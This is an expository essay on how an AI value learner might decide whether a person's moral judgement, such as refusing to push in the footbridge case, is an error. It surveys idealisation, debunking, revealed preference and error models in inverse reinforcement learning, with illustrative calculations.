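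Connie Rosati doubted that such an adviser would have any authority. In *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, Norlin (1995) reviews Rosati (1995) and reports her argument that a person's good must connect with what that person cares about, and that learning everything might change someone so much that the connection breaks. In *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, Beaulieu reports Rosati's further objection that these theories identify a person with her present motives and so leave no room for deciding what kind of person to be. Beaulieu replies that we can count her ideals among her motives. That helps when her ideals are clear, but less if the woman on the footbridge admires both the person who would save the five by any means and the person who would never lay hands on a stranger.

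David Enoch asked why anyone who thinks that desires create value should idealise those desires at all. As Sobel recounts, Enoch compared this to improving a watch. We replace a watch's battery because the time does not depend on the watch, and a better watch tracks it more reliably. If the watch's reading determined the time, we would have no reason to improve the watch. Similarly, if a person's desires make things good for her, it's unclear why we should improve her desires first. Enoch concluded that these theorists face a dilemma, because relying on actual desires gives absurd results, but the obvious reason for idealising them assumes that desires track a truth independent of them.

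Sobel answered with the example of an ice cream tasting. To find out which flavour a woman likes best, we might cleanse her palate between samples, vary the order, and make sure she is equally hungry each time. We can take these precautions without any idea which flavour ought to win. They make her respond to what the ice cream is actually like, and Sobel thinks information does the same for desires in general. Enoch continued the argument in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

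Sobel's answer seems right about ice cream, and it justifies correcting the woman's belief about whether the push will work. It is a weaker justification for calming her down. If she already knows exactly what pushing would be like, an hour of calm may change her response without improving her understanding of the option.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith also argues that even one person may have many idealised selves that disagree, because the outcome can depend on what she learns first or how she resolves her inner conflicts. He imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods and reliably turns its readers into egoists. An altruist would call this change brainwashing before reading the novel, but would be glad of it afterwards. Her later approval doesn't settle which view was right, since a good enough brainwasher could also make her approve of being brainwashed.

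She could choose the procedure herself, but she may be undecided about procedures too, or choose badly. Using the procedure her idealised self would choose is circular, because we would already need to know how to idealise her. Her judgment about the footbridge case might depend on whether she spent her first year of reflection reading Bentham or Kant.

One reply is that different ways of idealising her may mostly give the same result. Another is to accept some vagueness. Let *I* be the set of acceptable ways to idealise her. A learner could count her refusal as an error only if she would drop it under every member of *I*, and as a value only if she would keep it under every member. Otherwise the question stays open. This rule prevents the learner from selecting an idealisation for the verdict it gives, but somebody still has to choose *I*. A very broad *I* leaves almost every judgement open,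 while an *I* with only one procedure lets whoever chose it decide, in effect, whether her refusal is an error.

### Suspect origins

Some arguments concern how she came to her view rather than what she would think. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, adapt an example from the philosopher Richard Joyce. You believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, and then discover that somebody gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. The belief could still be true by luck, but you no longer have any reason to hold it, because the pill would have produced it whether or not it was true.

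An *evolutionary debunking argument* applies this reasoning to values:

1. Natural selection strongly shaped a certain value.
2. Natural selection does not track moral truth.
3. So the value is unjustified, unless something else supports it.

The standard can expose errors that a search for contradictions would miss, since the pill-taker's beliefs about trees may be perfectly consistent. But even a successful argument against the refusal to push in the footbridge case would show only that the refusal is unsupported, not that pushing is right.

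Critics usually object that such arguments prove too much. Natural selection presumably also shaped our dislike of pain, our love for our children and our wish to rescue people in danger. If that history discredits the refusal to push, it also discredits the wish to save the five, which leaves no reason to push either. Dale and Saad consider an ambitious version of the argument, on which all our values are deeply and irreparably mistaken. If that version were sound, nobody could make even a reasonable guess about which values to give a machine. Telling the machine to follow the true moral theory, whatever it is, would not help, because that instruction also rests on a value judgement.

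Dale and Saad find such sweeping arguments the least plausible, since it may be more reasonable to reject an argument than to abandon most of what we believe. Local arguments challenge only some moral beliefs. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer argue that evolution undermines the case for egoism but not for impartial benevolence, and Joshua Greene has argued that judgments like the refusal in the footbridge case deserve less trust than consequentialist ones.

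Anyone making a local argument has to explain why the value it targets is suspect when other evolved values are not. They usually say that the value responds to something morally irrelevant, such as whether the victim is within arm's reach. But calling distance morally irrelevant is itself a moral judgement, which needs independent support. So evidence about the origins of values cannot settle what counts as an error without another standard.

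The second premise also assumes that there is a moral truth that our evolved attitudes could fail to match. Showing that table manners could have been different doesn't debunk them, because our attitudes settle what good manners are. If a person's attitudes settle what she values in the same way, their history seems not to undermine her values. Dale and Saad answer that it still can. Suppose someone thinks that wasting food is always wrong, but would stop thinking so if she reflected with full information about how that attitude evolved. By her own standards, the evolutionary facts are then evidence against her belief. In this case the idealisation standard is the test of her belief, and the history is one of the facts she reflects on.

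Dale and Saad claim that anyone who wants to give AI systems good values must deal with debunking arguments, even if they are unsound. People might want a machine to consider where their values came from. A capable machine could also meet a debunking argument after its release and abandon values it had correctly learned from human behaviour. Training it to accept some debunking arguments is also risky. A machine that learns to discount favouritism towards our own species because it comes from tribal instincts might go on to discount loyalty to friends and family.

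They recommend building machines that revise their values too little rather than too much in response to such arguments, because a wrong update could make an otherwise safe machine dangerous, while a correct one would not make an otherwise dangerous machine safe. This is a good reason for caution in a powerful system, provided that people can correct it later. In the footbridge case, a learner should therefore not discard the refusal solely because of an account of its origins.

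### Moral facts

Under the most demanding standard, a judgement is an error if it is false. On this view, there are moral facts that hold whatever anyone thinks or would think after reflection. Pushing the man is either permissible or not, and the woman is mistaken if she believes the opposite of what is true.

Its main attraction is that it lets us condemn values that no amount of information or consistency would remove. A sadist might know all the facts, reason flawlessly, and still enjoy cruelty, in which case idealisation has to count the cruelty among his values. Dale and Saad cite the existence of sadists and humanity's moral record as reasons to doubt that AI should simply serve human preferences.

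But a learner can't detect moral facts directly. It can only consult moral arguments and people's judgements, which are what it was trying to sort into values and errors. Finding out what is moral is also a different task from finding out what someone values. If the learner finds that the sadist's cruelty is wrong, it has learned something important about how to act, but it hasn't learned that he doesn't value cruelty.

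Someone who believes in moral facts can reply that careful human judgement is a fallible guide to them, as a watch is to the time. This gives them a reason to improve the judge even if they deny that idealisation creates value. Enoch said that the opposing view, on which it does create value, lacks such a reason. In ordinary cases, the two camps could ask people the same questions under the same conditions. They would disagree about the sadist, and perhaps about the footbridge, if informed people still refused to push and the moral facts favoured pushing.

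### Choices made under suspect conditions

Economists face a practical version of this problem when they judge whether a policy makes people better off. They traditionally inferred what people prefer from what they choose. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes how AI researchers adopted this approach, although people's choices vary with details such as the wording of the options.

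Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a way to allow for such variation in *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2009). They describe each choice situation as a pair (*X*, *d*), where *X* is the set of options and *d* is a condition such as time pressure or the order of a menu. They rank *x* above *y* if the person never chooses *y* when *x* is available. This ranking cannot form a cycle. If it did, we could offer her all the options in the cycle and nothing else, and she would have to choose one of them even though she never chooses any of them when the option ranked above it is available.

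The ranking is often incomplete. If the woman refuses to push when she is alarmed but pushes when she is calm, neither option ranks above the other, because she sometimes chooses each when the other is available. Bernheim and Rangel therefore allow the analyst to discard a choice if outside evidence, such as findings from psychology or neuroscience, suggests that the person misperceived her situation, as an American visitor to London does when he looks left before stepping into the road. Discarding choices can only add to the ranking, because it leaves fewer choices that could conflict. Pushing ranks above refusing if the analyst discards the alarmed choice, but refusing ranks above pushing if the analyst instead discards the calm one, perhaps because someone had talked her into it.

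Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden criticized this way of cleaning up choices in *Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent* (2016). They argued that it models a human being as a rational agent with stable preferences, trapped inside a psychological shell that distorts what the agent does. On this model, removing the shell's influence reveals the true preferences. They found no good psychological reason to believe in this inner agent.

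A cafeteria customer might take cake when the cake is at the front and fruit when the fruit is. Even if she had perfect attention and self-control and knew exactly how each would taste and affect her health, she might still prefer whichever she saw first. She would not be making a reasoning error, and better reasoning might not reveal an existing fixed preference. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues similarly argue that people construct their preferences from reasons and values rather than having them ready-made.

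The charge applies to some parts of Bernheim and Rangel's work more than others. They build their ranking from choices alone and need no inner agent to define it. We also don't need one to see that the visitor in London has made a mistake, since she wants to cross the road alive and has a false belief about where the traffic is. The charge is stronger when an analyst discards choices because the person was upset or tempted, and treats the rest as what she really wanted.

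It also bears on inverse reinforcement learning, where the reward function and the planner resemble the inner agent and its shell. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that we cannot identify a person's reward function from behaviour alone. If Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden are right, a person may sometimes have no single reward function. The woman on the footbridge might have no settled view about using people as a means until someone asks her to form one.

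### What a learner must know about the refusal

Each standard requires different knowledge before a learner can call the footbridge refusal an error, and much of that knowledge is moral.

| Standard | What the learner must know first | Where it could find out |
|---|---|---|
| False factual belief | She holds a belief that is false where the learner will act, and would favour pushing without it | Asking her what she expects, checking the facts, and asking again |
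| Conflict with an accepted principle | A principle she accepts requires pushing, and she would keep it and give up the refusal | Showing her the conflict and seeing which side she revises |
| Full information and good reasoning | Which idealisations are acceptable, and that she would favour pushing under all of them | Partly from giving her facts and time to think; the rest is prediction and a moral choice of procedure |
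| Suspect origin | What produced the refusal, why that process is unreliable here but not about saving lives, and that nothing else supports the refusal | Psychology for the cause, moral argument for the unreliability |
| Moral fact | There are moral facts independent of her attitudes, and they make refusing wrong | Moral argument, with considered judgements as fallible evidence |

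## Modelling ignorance and limited reasoning

A standard defines what would make the woman's refusal an error, but the learner still has to work out whether she made one. For that it needs an error model, which gives the probability of each thing she might do, given her values and her limits. The learner can then use what she did to infer which values and limits would make it likely. It cannot learn the error model from behaviour alone, so somebody has to specify it.

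### Treating every mistake as noise

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, list the three models that most programs use. One assumes perfect choice. Another is Boltzmann rationality, and the third is a close relative on which people give up some reward to keep their behaviour varied. The formula for Boltzmann rationality is

*P*(*a*|*s*) ∝ exp(*β* *Q*\*(*s*,*a*)).

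Here *Q*\*(*s*,*a*) is the total reward a person can expect if she takes action *a* in situation *s* and acts as well as possible afterwards. *β* measures how reliably she picks the best action. At *β* = 0 she picks at random, and as *β* grows she picks it more often. If the party is worth 0.8 to her, the cleaning is worth 0.3 and *β* is 2, she will go to the party about 73% of the time.

Economists use the same formula but usually explain the randomness differently. As *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes, they assume that people always choose their best option, without mistakes, and that the choices look random only because the observer sees just part of what the person sees. A colleague who cycles to work except when her knee hurts will seem erratic to anyone who doesn't know about the knee.

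The learner uses Bayes' rule to work backwards from a person's choice to her values. The probability that she has certain values, given her choice, is proportional to the probability the learner gave those values beforehand times the probability that someone with those values would make that choice. Jern, Lucas and Kemp (2017) tested whether people reason this way in *People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making*. Participants ranked 47 choices between bundles of items, such as candies, by how strongly each suggested a liking for item X. Taking one piece of X over single pieces of four other candies is strong evidence. Taking X together with three other candies, when the alternative is a single piece of something else, is weak evidence because nearly everyone would do that.

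Some invented numbers show why. Suppose that each candy is worth 1 to an ordinary person, that X is worth 3 to a fan of X, and that *β* is 1. From the five single candies, a fan picks X 65% of the time and an ordinary person 20% of the time. If we start with even odds, this choice raises the probability that the chooser is a fan to 76%. But both kinds of people take the bundle of four more than 95% of the time, so choosing it raises the probability only to 51%. The participants' rankings agreed with a model of this kind. In another experiment, Jern and colleagues found that people don't expect others to choose the best option every time, so people seem to allow for some noise when they judge others' choices.

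Boltzmann rationality makes the better option the more likely choice for any positive *β*, so it allows for occasional lapses but not for someone who makes the same mistake most of the time. Suppose a smoker who wants to quit smokes on 90 evenings out of 100. The model fits his choices best if he values smoking more than abstaining by ln(9)/*β*, or about 2.2/*β*. Lowering *β* does not help, because it moves the predicted choices towards an even split but never past it. If he kept smoking at the same rate for another 900 evenings, the extra data would make the learner more confident in the wrong answer.

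### Adding false beliefs and temptation

Evans and colleagues replaced the single noise parameter with a fuller description of the person. In their model, an agent is a list of five things, θ = (*p*(*s*), *U*, *Y*, *k*, *α*):

- *p*(*s*) is what the agent believes about the world, such as how likely it is that a restaurant is open.
- *U* is the agent's utility function, which plays the part of the reward function.
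- *Y* is the agent's type, which determines whether the agent discounts the future and, if so, whether it foresees its own changes of mind.
- *k* is how steeply the agent discounts the future.
- *α* is how reliably the agent chooses, like *β* above.

Bayes' rule then gives *P*(θ|actions) ∝ *P*(actions|θ) *P*(θ). The learner infers the person's beliefs, values and weaknesses together, and can trade one off against another. Evans and colleagues gave every parameter value within fixed limits the same prior probability. Their grid world was small enough for a computer to evaluate a fine grid of parameter combinations.

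The discount is *hyperbolic*, meaning the agent multiplies the utility of an outcome at delay *d* by 1/(1 + *kd*). With *k* = 1 and delays in days, $100 today counts as 100 and $110 tomorrow counts as 55, so the agent takes the $100. If both payments come thirty days later, they count as about 3.2 and 3.4, so the agent prefers to wait for the $110. When the thirtieth day arrives, the agent changes its mind and takes the $100.

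Agents differ in whether they anticipate this. A *naive* agent assumes that its later self will rank the options as it does now, while a *sophisticated* agent predicts its later choices correctly. In the program, a naive agent imagining a future choice measures delays from the present, whereas a sophisticated agent measures them from the time of that choice, as it will when it actually chooses.

Evans and colleagues illustrate the difference with two diners, Alice and Beth. In a simplified version with invented numbers, a vegetarian cafe is five steps away and worth 15, a donut shop three steps along the same road is worth 6, and *k* is 1. From the start, the cafe counts as 15/6 = 2.5 and the donuts as 6/4 = 1.5, so Alice, who is naive, sets off for the cafe. At the door of the donut shop, the cafe is two steps away and counts as 15/3 = 5, but the donuts now count as 6, so she goes in. Beth,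 who is sophisticated, knows she would do the same, so she takes a seven-step route that avoids the donut shop. From the start, the cafe by this route counts as 15/8, or about 1.9, which is still more than the 1.5 for the donuts she would otherwise end up with.

Alice's path is wasteful whichever place she prefers, since a diner who wanted donuts would not usually head past them towards a cafe. A learner that models naive discounting can account for the path. With the numbers above, Alice would set out for the cafe only if it were worth more than 9, and she would give in to the donuts only if the cafe were worth less than 18. A learner that models only noise can fit the path only by treating her choices as very unreliable.

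One diner ate three meals, choosing the donut store twice and the cafe once. On the trip to the cafe, the diner took the long way round, as Beth did. Even though the diner chose the donut store more often, the model gave a probability of 0.59 (±0.05) that the diner preferred the cafe. This probability rose when the researchers assigned a lower prior probability to very noisy choosers. A version of the model without time inconsistency inferred that the diner preferred donuts and could explain the cafe trip only as noise.

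Evans and colleagues then showed the same three meals to 50 people, and 54% of them thought the diner preferred the cafe. This is close to the model's 0.59, but the reported margin of 7 points includes an even split, so the result is weak evidence that people favour the cafe. It is better evidence that people don't simply count choices, since anyone who did would have said donuts.

Another of their experiments supports the model more directly. The researchers told 120 people that the diner knew the restaurants well, and showed them two earlier meals that suggested a liking for the cafe. They rated highest the explanations in which Alice gave in to temptation and Beth avoided it. Participants without this background more often explained the routes by false beliefs or ordinary preferences, for example that Alice didn't know about a closer donut store. The model's three most probable explanations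 were also the participants' top three.

Agreement with human judges is a limited test, because the judges and the model could be wrong in the same way. Evans and colleagues acknowledge this and list finding a different standard as a priority. The model also relies on the normative assumption that the diner's real preferences are the undiscounted ones. Someone who thinks pleasure now really is worth more than pleasure later would say that Alice changed her mind and got what she wanted.

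### The refusal to push as a problem of inference

The same method applies to the footbridge. All the probabilities in this example are invented, to show how the reasoning works. Suppose that a learner considers three explanations for the woman's refusal:

- She has a constraint against using people, and refuses with probability 0.95.
- She counts only lives but doubts that the push will work. She refuses with probability 0.9, which falls to 0.1 once someone assures her that it will.
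- She counts only lives and believes the push will work, but her choices are noisy, so she refuses with probability 0.2.

Boltzmann rationality gives the third probability if pushing saves a net four lives and *β* is about 0.35 per life. The learner starts with equal probabilities for the three explanations. The woman refuses, receives the assurance, and refuses again.

| Explanation | Refuses at first | Refuses after the assurance | Refuses both times | Probability after the first refusal | Probability after both |
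|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constraint on using people | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.9025 | 0.46 | 0.87 |
| Doubt about the push | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.44 | 0.09 |
| Noise | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.04 |

The first refusal is evidence against noise but hardly distinguishes the constraint from the doubt. The second provides most of the evidence for telling those two apart, because a doubter would probably have changed her answer. We get the last column by dividing each product by the sum of the three, 1.0325.

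The calculation assumes that she believes the assurance. If a doubter would be only half convinced and would still refuse with probability 0.6, the probability of the constraint is 0.61 and that of the doubt is 0.36. Experiments are needed to measure how often people doubt that the push will work. Multiplying the two probabilities also assumes that the refusals are independent once we know her reason. If she repeats her answer only to seem consistent, the learner can infer less from the second refusal.

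A more serious problem is that the figure of 0.87 depends on which explanations the learner left out. A fourth possible explanation is that she counts only lives and believes the push will work, but alarm stops her from pushing. She would then refuse with probability 0.95 both times, because the assurance does not calm her. If the learner includes this explanation and starts with all four equally probable, the constraint and the alarm each get about 0.47, the doubt gets 0.05 and the noise 0.02.

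Repeating the assurance will never help the learner choose between these two explanations. Both give the same probability to everything she does in the test, so their relative probabilities stay where the learner set them at the start. A learner that starts by assigning alarm three times the probability of a constraint will end with the same ratio. Correcting someone's factual beliefs can show whether ignorance explains her choice, but it does not distinguish between the remaining explanations.

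### When the error model is wrong

Every model of a human being will be wrong in some way, and an error model that leaves out alarm is one example. The importance of a mistake depends on how badly it affects the inferred values.

In Skalse and Abate's formal analysis, a person's true values generate her behaviour by one process, *g*, while the learner assumes another, *f*. With unlimited data, the learner settles on a reward function that would produce the same behaviour under *f*. They call *f* *robust* to the mistake if this reward function is always equivalent to the true one. One strict kind of equivalence they study requires both reward functions to rank all policies in the same order. This holds only when one function can be turned into the other by three kinds of harmless change: multiplying all rewards by a positive number, adding and subtracting numbers assigned to situations in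 a way that cancels out over time, and moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the action's average reward.

They also prove a lemma that makes the definition easy to use. If a model works when it is correct, it tolerates exactly those mistakes that have the same effect as replacing the true reward function with an equivalent one. Suppose that the learner assumes *β* = 1, but the woman chooses more reliably, with *β* = 3. She then behaves exactly like someone with *β* = 1 whose rewards are all three times as large, so the learner will overestimate how much she cares but rank her options correctly. The smoker's craving, by contrast, raises the apparent value of only one option. No harmless change to his reward function would have the same effect, so the learner ranks his options incorrectly.

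The equivalence test treats a slight error and a complete reversal alike, so Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measured the size of the error instead. Ordinary numerical distance would be misleading, because doubling every reward changes the numbers a lot without changing what the reward function recommends, and a function with tiny rewards is numerically close to its exact opposite. They therefore used a distance from 0 to 1 that first removes differences that don't affect how policies are ranked, and is 0 only when two reward functions rank all policies identically. They concluded that very mild mistakes in the behavioural model can produce very large errors in the inferred rewards.

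For example, suppose a person choosing between two options picks the first 51% of the time. Boltzmann rationality implies that she slightly prefers it. If a small bias that the learner ignores lowers this to 49%, the learner infers that she prefers the second. The distance between the two inferred reward functions is 1, the largest possible, even though her choices changed by only two percentage points. The reversed inference matters little if the options are almost equally good, but it could be disastrous if she chooses almost evenly because the decision is so important that she is too agitated to choose reliably.

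Joey Hong, Kush Bhatia and Anca Dragan reached a more hopeful conclusion in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022). They too found that small biases can cause arbitrarily large errors if chosen to do the most damage. But they identified conditions under which the error in the inferred rewards grows at most in proportion to the error in the human model. Skalse and Abate object to these conditions. The paper's analysis uses ordinary numerical distance and assumes that one reward function fits the data best, although usually many fit equally well. Many of its results also require "strong log-concavity", roughly that the fit gets steadily and sharply worse further from the best reward function. Hong and colleagues did not show that this is typical.

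These results are compatible because one concerns what can go wrong in general and the other concerns what happens in well-behaved cases. The footbridge refusal does not look like a well-behaved case, because a constraint and an alarm fit the woman's answers equally well. There is therefore no single best explanation that the learner could get approximately right.

### When mistakes and uncertainty help

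A learner that has a correct model of a person's irrationality can infer more about her rewards from her behaviour than it could if she were perfectly rational. Lawrence Chan, Andrew Critch and Anca Dragan showed this in *Human irrationality: both bad and good for reward inference* (2021). They altered the standard equation for optimal planning to represent various kinds of irrationality, then studied what a learner could infer from the resulting behaviour. A learner that treated systematic irrationality as noise sometimes did worse than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept its initial guess.

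Alice's trip to the donut shop shows why. If a diner who did not discount the future walked to the cafe, the learner could infer only that the cafe was worth more than 6, the value of the donuts. From Alice's failed attempt, the learner can infer that the cafe is worth between 9 and 18, because she would not have set out for a less attractive cafe and would have kept going to a more attractive one. But the learner needs to know how steeply she discounts. If *k* is really ½, the correct range is 8.4 to 12, and a learner that assumes *k* = 1 will consider values that are much too high.

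Uncertainty about the facts can help in a similar way. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw and Russell, 2021) studies a series of yes-or-no decisions, such as whether an emergency doctor should treat a patient for a heart attack. Let *c* be the loss from treating someone who is not having one, and 1 − *c* the loss from failing to treat someone who is. If the probability of a heart attack is *q*, treating has an expected loss of *c*(1 − *q*) and not treating has an expected loss of (1 − *c*)*q*. The doctor should therefore treat whenever *q* is at least *c*.

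If every test were conclusive, *q* would always be 0 or 1, and all competent doctors would make the same decisions whatever they thought about the two kinds of mistake, so an observer could not work out *c* from any number of cases. In doubtful cases, doctors' decisions depend on how they weigh those mistakes. A doctor who starts treating at a probability of 10% cares more about missed heart attacks than one who waits for 40%. Laidlaw and Russell prove that an observer can estimate *c* as precisely as they like if enough cases fall near the threshold. Halving the margin of error takes about twice as many cases.

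Their main theorem assumes that the doctor minimises expected cost, and that both the doctor and the observer know the true probabilities. They then relax the first assumption. A doctor might use only some of the information in a patient's records, and follow the best rule under that restriction. The observer can still recover *c* if they know the restriction. Under a further smoothness condition, the observer needs to know only a family of restrictions that includes it. This covers some kinds of limited attention, but not a doctor whose judgement fails in ways that the family doesn't include.

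We can apply the idea to the footbridge by varying *p*, the chance that the push works. Someone who counts only deaths will push to save five people whenever *p* is above 20%. If the woman also treats using someone as equivalent to *w* extra deaths, and *N* people are on the track, she should push whenever *Np*, the expected number of people saved, is greater than 1 + *w*. With *N* = 5 and *w* = 2, she pushes only when *p* is above 60%. In the usual version, where the push is certain to work, she and the person who counts only deaths would both push, so we couldn't tell them apart.

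Someone with *w* = 9 would never push to save five people, but she would push to save fifty if the chance of success were above 20%. Someone with an absolute constraint would refuse however many people it would save. These questions therefore measure how much weight a person gives to not using people, which the standard case cannot measure. They don't show whether that weight comes from conviction or alarm, since a strong enough alarm could produce the same thresholds.

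### Limited attention and imperfect teachers

Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, modelled drivers who cannot attend to everything on the road. Each simulated driver chooses a set of objects to think about, plans perfectly as if nothing else existed, and then drives in the full scene. The driver tends to choose small sets that lead to good plans, but also has habits of attention, such as ignoring ice after years of driving in southern California.

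The researchers gave 1,000 simulated drivers different habits and tried to infer the habits from their routes. They recovered habits about ice and traffic cones well, but habits about parked cars less well. Hitting a parked car carries such a large penalty that drivers noticed the cars anyway, which hid their habits. In later tests on ten traffic scenes from real roads, the method recovered other habits from 80 short drives, or about 12 minutes of driving.

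They also tested whether ordinary inverse reinforcement learning could explain a driver who ignores ice. The method had to assume that the driver saw everything, so they let it add a bonus for driving on ice and adjust the driver's noise and discounting. The resulting policy still matched poorly. It was more erratic than the original, sometimes failed to reach the goal, and mostly used only one of the two icy patches that the real driver crossed about equally often. In one respect this is better than the smoker's case, because the poor fit would show that the learner's model was wrong.

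The method assumes that the learner already knows the driver's goals, and uses them to infer the driver's biases. That is reasonable for driving, where almost everybody wants to arrive without a crash, but in the footbridge case we are trying to find out the woman's goals. Banerjee and colleagues tested the method only on simulated drivers, and they leave testing on people and inferring goals and biases together to future work.

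Another approach limits the size of people's errors without describing them. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) considers several people who imperfectly pursue the same reward function. For each person *k*, the learner is given a number *ε*ₖ and assumes that the person's behaviour earns at most *ε*ₖ less reward than the best possible behaviour. The learner keeps only the reward functions that satisfy this assumption for every person, so each additional person can shrink the set but never enlarge it.

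None of these people needs to be close to optimal, provided that their combined behaviour reveals enough about the reward function. The researchers tested this in a 20 × 20 grid with 20 shortcut portals. In the harder test, each demonstrator knew about only one portal. The researchers scored each inferred reward function by how far the truly best behaviour fell short of the highest reward possible under that function, so lower was better. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, their method's score fell from 0.389 to 0.043. A standard method based on noisy choice barely improved, from 0.564 to 0.550, because it treated what the demonstrators did most often as what they valued.

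The grid shows that a learner can combine people's partial knowledge without copying their ignorance, but this works there because different demonstrators missed different portals. Adding more people would not reveal a blind spot that everyone shared, and a widespread alarm about pushing people could be one. Kim and colleagues also assume that the bounds are correct, though they acknowledge that the bounds may be unknown in practice. It is hard to see how anyone could judge how far a person falls short of her own values without already knowing a good deal about those values. People who disagree about the footbridge also may not share a reward function.

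### Testing people instead of watching them

Since several explanations can fit the same behaviour, an observer may have to change the situation and see what happens. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies when this helps. In its model, a user repeatedly chooses between slot machines, while an observer sees which machine she plays but not what it pays. The user learns by a standard method in which her chance of playing a machine roughly matches how likely she thinks it is to be the best.

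Suppose she overlooks half of her wins, and two machines pay out 80% and 40% of the time. To her they seem to pay out 40% and 20% of the time, so she will play exactly like a user who notices every win and whose machines pay out at those rates. An observer who doesn't know the payout rates can't tell the two users apart, however long they watch. Biechy and colleagues prove this for any fixed bias of this type, and in their simulations three methods of classifying users did no better than chance.

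A user with *confirmation bias* tends to register a loss as a win when she expects a win, and does so more often the surer she is. The observer can test for this by making a machine lose several times in a row. An unbiased user gives up on the machine, but a biased user misreads losses as wins and keeps playing. In one set of simulations, 16 forced losses were enough to separate the two types almost completely. When the observer could interfere only with machines the user chose freely, it took 27 rounds.

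The test does not work on the user who overlooks half of her wins, because she recognises losses just as well as a user who sees every outcome correctly. An intervention identifies a bias only if people with the bias respond to it differently from people without it. It remains an open question whether an observer could detect confirmation bias just by watching. The simulations included no human users, and Biechy and colleagues point out that 16 failures in a row would drive most real users away. They also say that nobody should fabricate outcomes to test people.

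Assuring the woman that the push will work is an honest intervention of the same kind. It separates doubt from the other explanations because only a doubter has a reason to respond. To separate the constraint from the alarm, we need a change that affects only one of them. Suppose the man is standing on a trapdoor, and she could drop him into the trolley's path by pulling a distant lever. She would still be using him, but she would not have to attack him by hand. Let the probability that she refuses be 0.95 if she has a constraint on using people and 0.3 if alarm was stopping her (these numbers are again invented). If the two explanations were equally likely beforehand, the probability of the constraint rises to 0.76 if she refuses to pull the lever, and the probability of alarm rises to 0.93 if she pulls it.

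But pulling the lever would also fit a fifth explanation, that she sincerely believes it is worse to kill someone with your own hands. She would then refuse to push and agree to pull the lever, just as an alarmed person would. From the test, the learner learns that physical contact makes a difference to her. To try to find out whether it *should* make a difference by her own standards, the learner could point out the contrast and ask her which answer she wants to change.

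## Allowing for people who are still learning

Most of the error models so far describe a person whose beliefs, habits and weaknesses stay the same while somebody watches her, but people learn. A woman who moves to a new town may try four bad restaurants before she finds the one she will visit every Friday for years. An observer who left after the first month might wrongly conclude that she likes bad food. Her earlier choices weren't mistakes either, because eating at a restaurant is a sensible way to find out whether it is good.

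Early choices can therefore mislead an observer even when the person reasons well, and early moral judgements might do the same. If the woman on the footbridge refuses to push only because her moral learning is unfinished, a machine that observes her today will record a view she would later give up.

### Watching someone find out what she likes

Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, studied a simpler version of this problem, in which a person is still learning which actions reward her most. They call the person the *learner* and the machine watching her the *predictor*. In each round, the learner picks an action and finds out how rewarding it was. The predictor sees the action but not the reward, and has to guess her reward function, *R*\*.

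Suppose Maya has just subscribed to a film service. On a scale from 0 to 1, her enjoyment would be 0.9 for thrillers, 0.6 for comedies and 0.1 for documentaries, but she doesn't know this yet. She watches a documentary on each of the first two evenings, a comedy on each of the next two, and a thriller every evening after that. A program that assumed she already knew her tastes would conclude after four evenings that she liked thrillers least.

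To do better, the predictor needs an assumption about how Maya learns. Abdel Sadek and colleagues consider two. A *no-regret learner* may start badly, but her average loss per round shrinks towards zero. After *T* rounds,

Σₜ [*R*\*(*a*\*) − *R*\*(*a*ₜ)] ≤ *f*(*T*),

where *a*\* is the best action, *a*ₜ is the action she picked in round *t*, and *f*(*T*) grows more slowly than *T*. Maya loses 0.8 on each documentary and 0.3 on each comedy. Her total loss is 2.2, and it stays there however long she keeps the subscription.

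A *Boltzmann learner* picks each option with a probability that depends on her current estimates of the rewards. Her estimates approach the truth, but she still sometimes picks worse options, however much she has learned.

The researchers also measure the predictor's error in several ways. The most lenient is the *best-response distance*, which adds up how much Maya would lose if she watched whatever the predictor ranked highest each evening. A stricter measure compares how often a Boltzmann chooser would pick each option under the guessed rewards and under the true ones. Another strict measure adds up each round's largest gap between an option's guessed and true rewards.

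### Finding the favourite and missing the rest

For a no-regret learner, a simple rule does well on the lenient measure. The predictor gives a reward of 1 to whatever she picked last time and 0 to everything else. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that this keeps the best-response distance to at most 1 + *f*(*T*) in the *stateless* case, where she faces the same options every time. The rule repeats her choices one round late, so it also repeats her losses. The extra 1 covers the first guess. If the predictor starts by guessing comedies for Maya, it loses 0.3 on the first evening, a total of 2.2 over the next four, and nothing after that.

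Armstrong and Mindermann paired this same reward function with their greedy planner, and that pairing fits any behaviour without explaining it. The reward function is good enough here because the predictor only has to predict Maya's favourite.

Learning how much she likes the other options is much harder. Suppose Leo watches a thriller every evening from the first. He might get a reward of 1 from thrillers and 0 from the other genres, or he might get 1/3 from each genre and not care what he watches. He has no regret in either case. Whatever reward the predictor guesses for thrillers, the guess will be wrong by at least 1/3 in one of the two cases, and observing more evenings won't help. Abdel Sadek and colleagues use a pair of reward functions like this to prove that, on both of the stricter measures, no predictor can guarantee that its average error will shrink.

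The missing information matters as soon as the options change. If the service loses its thrillers, one version of Leo will happily watch a comedy and the other will cancel his subscription. Somebody who has never broken a promise might think promises barely outweigh convenience, or that they outweigh almost anything. A machine that has only observed her keeping promises can't predict whether she would break one to drive a neighbour to hospital.

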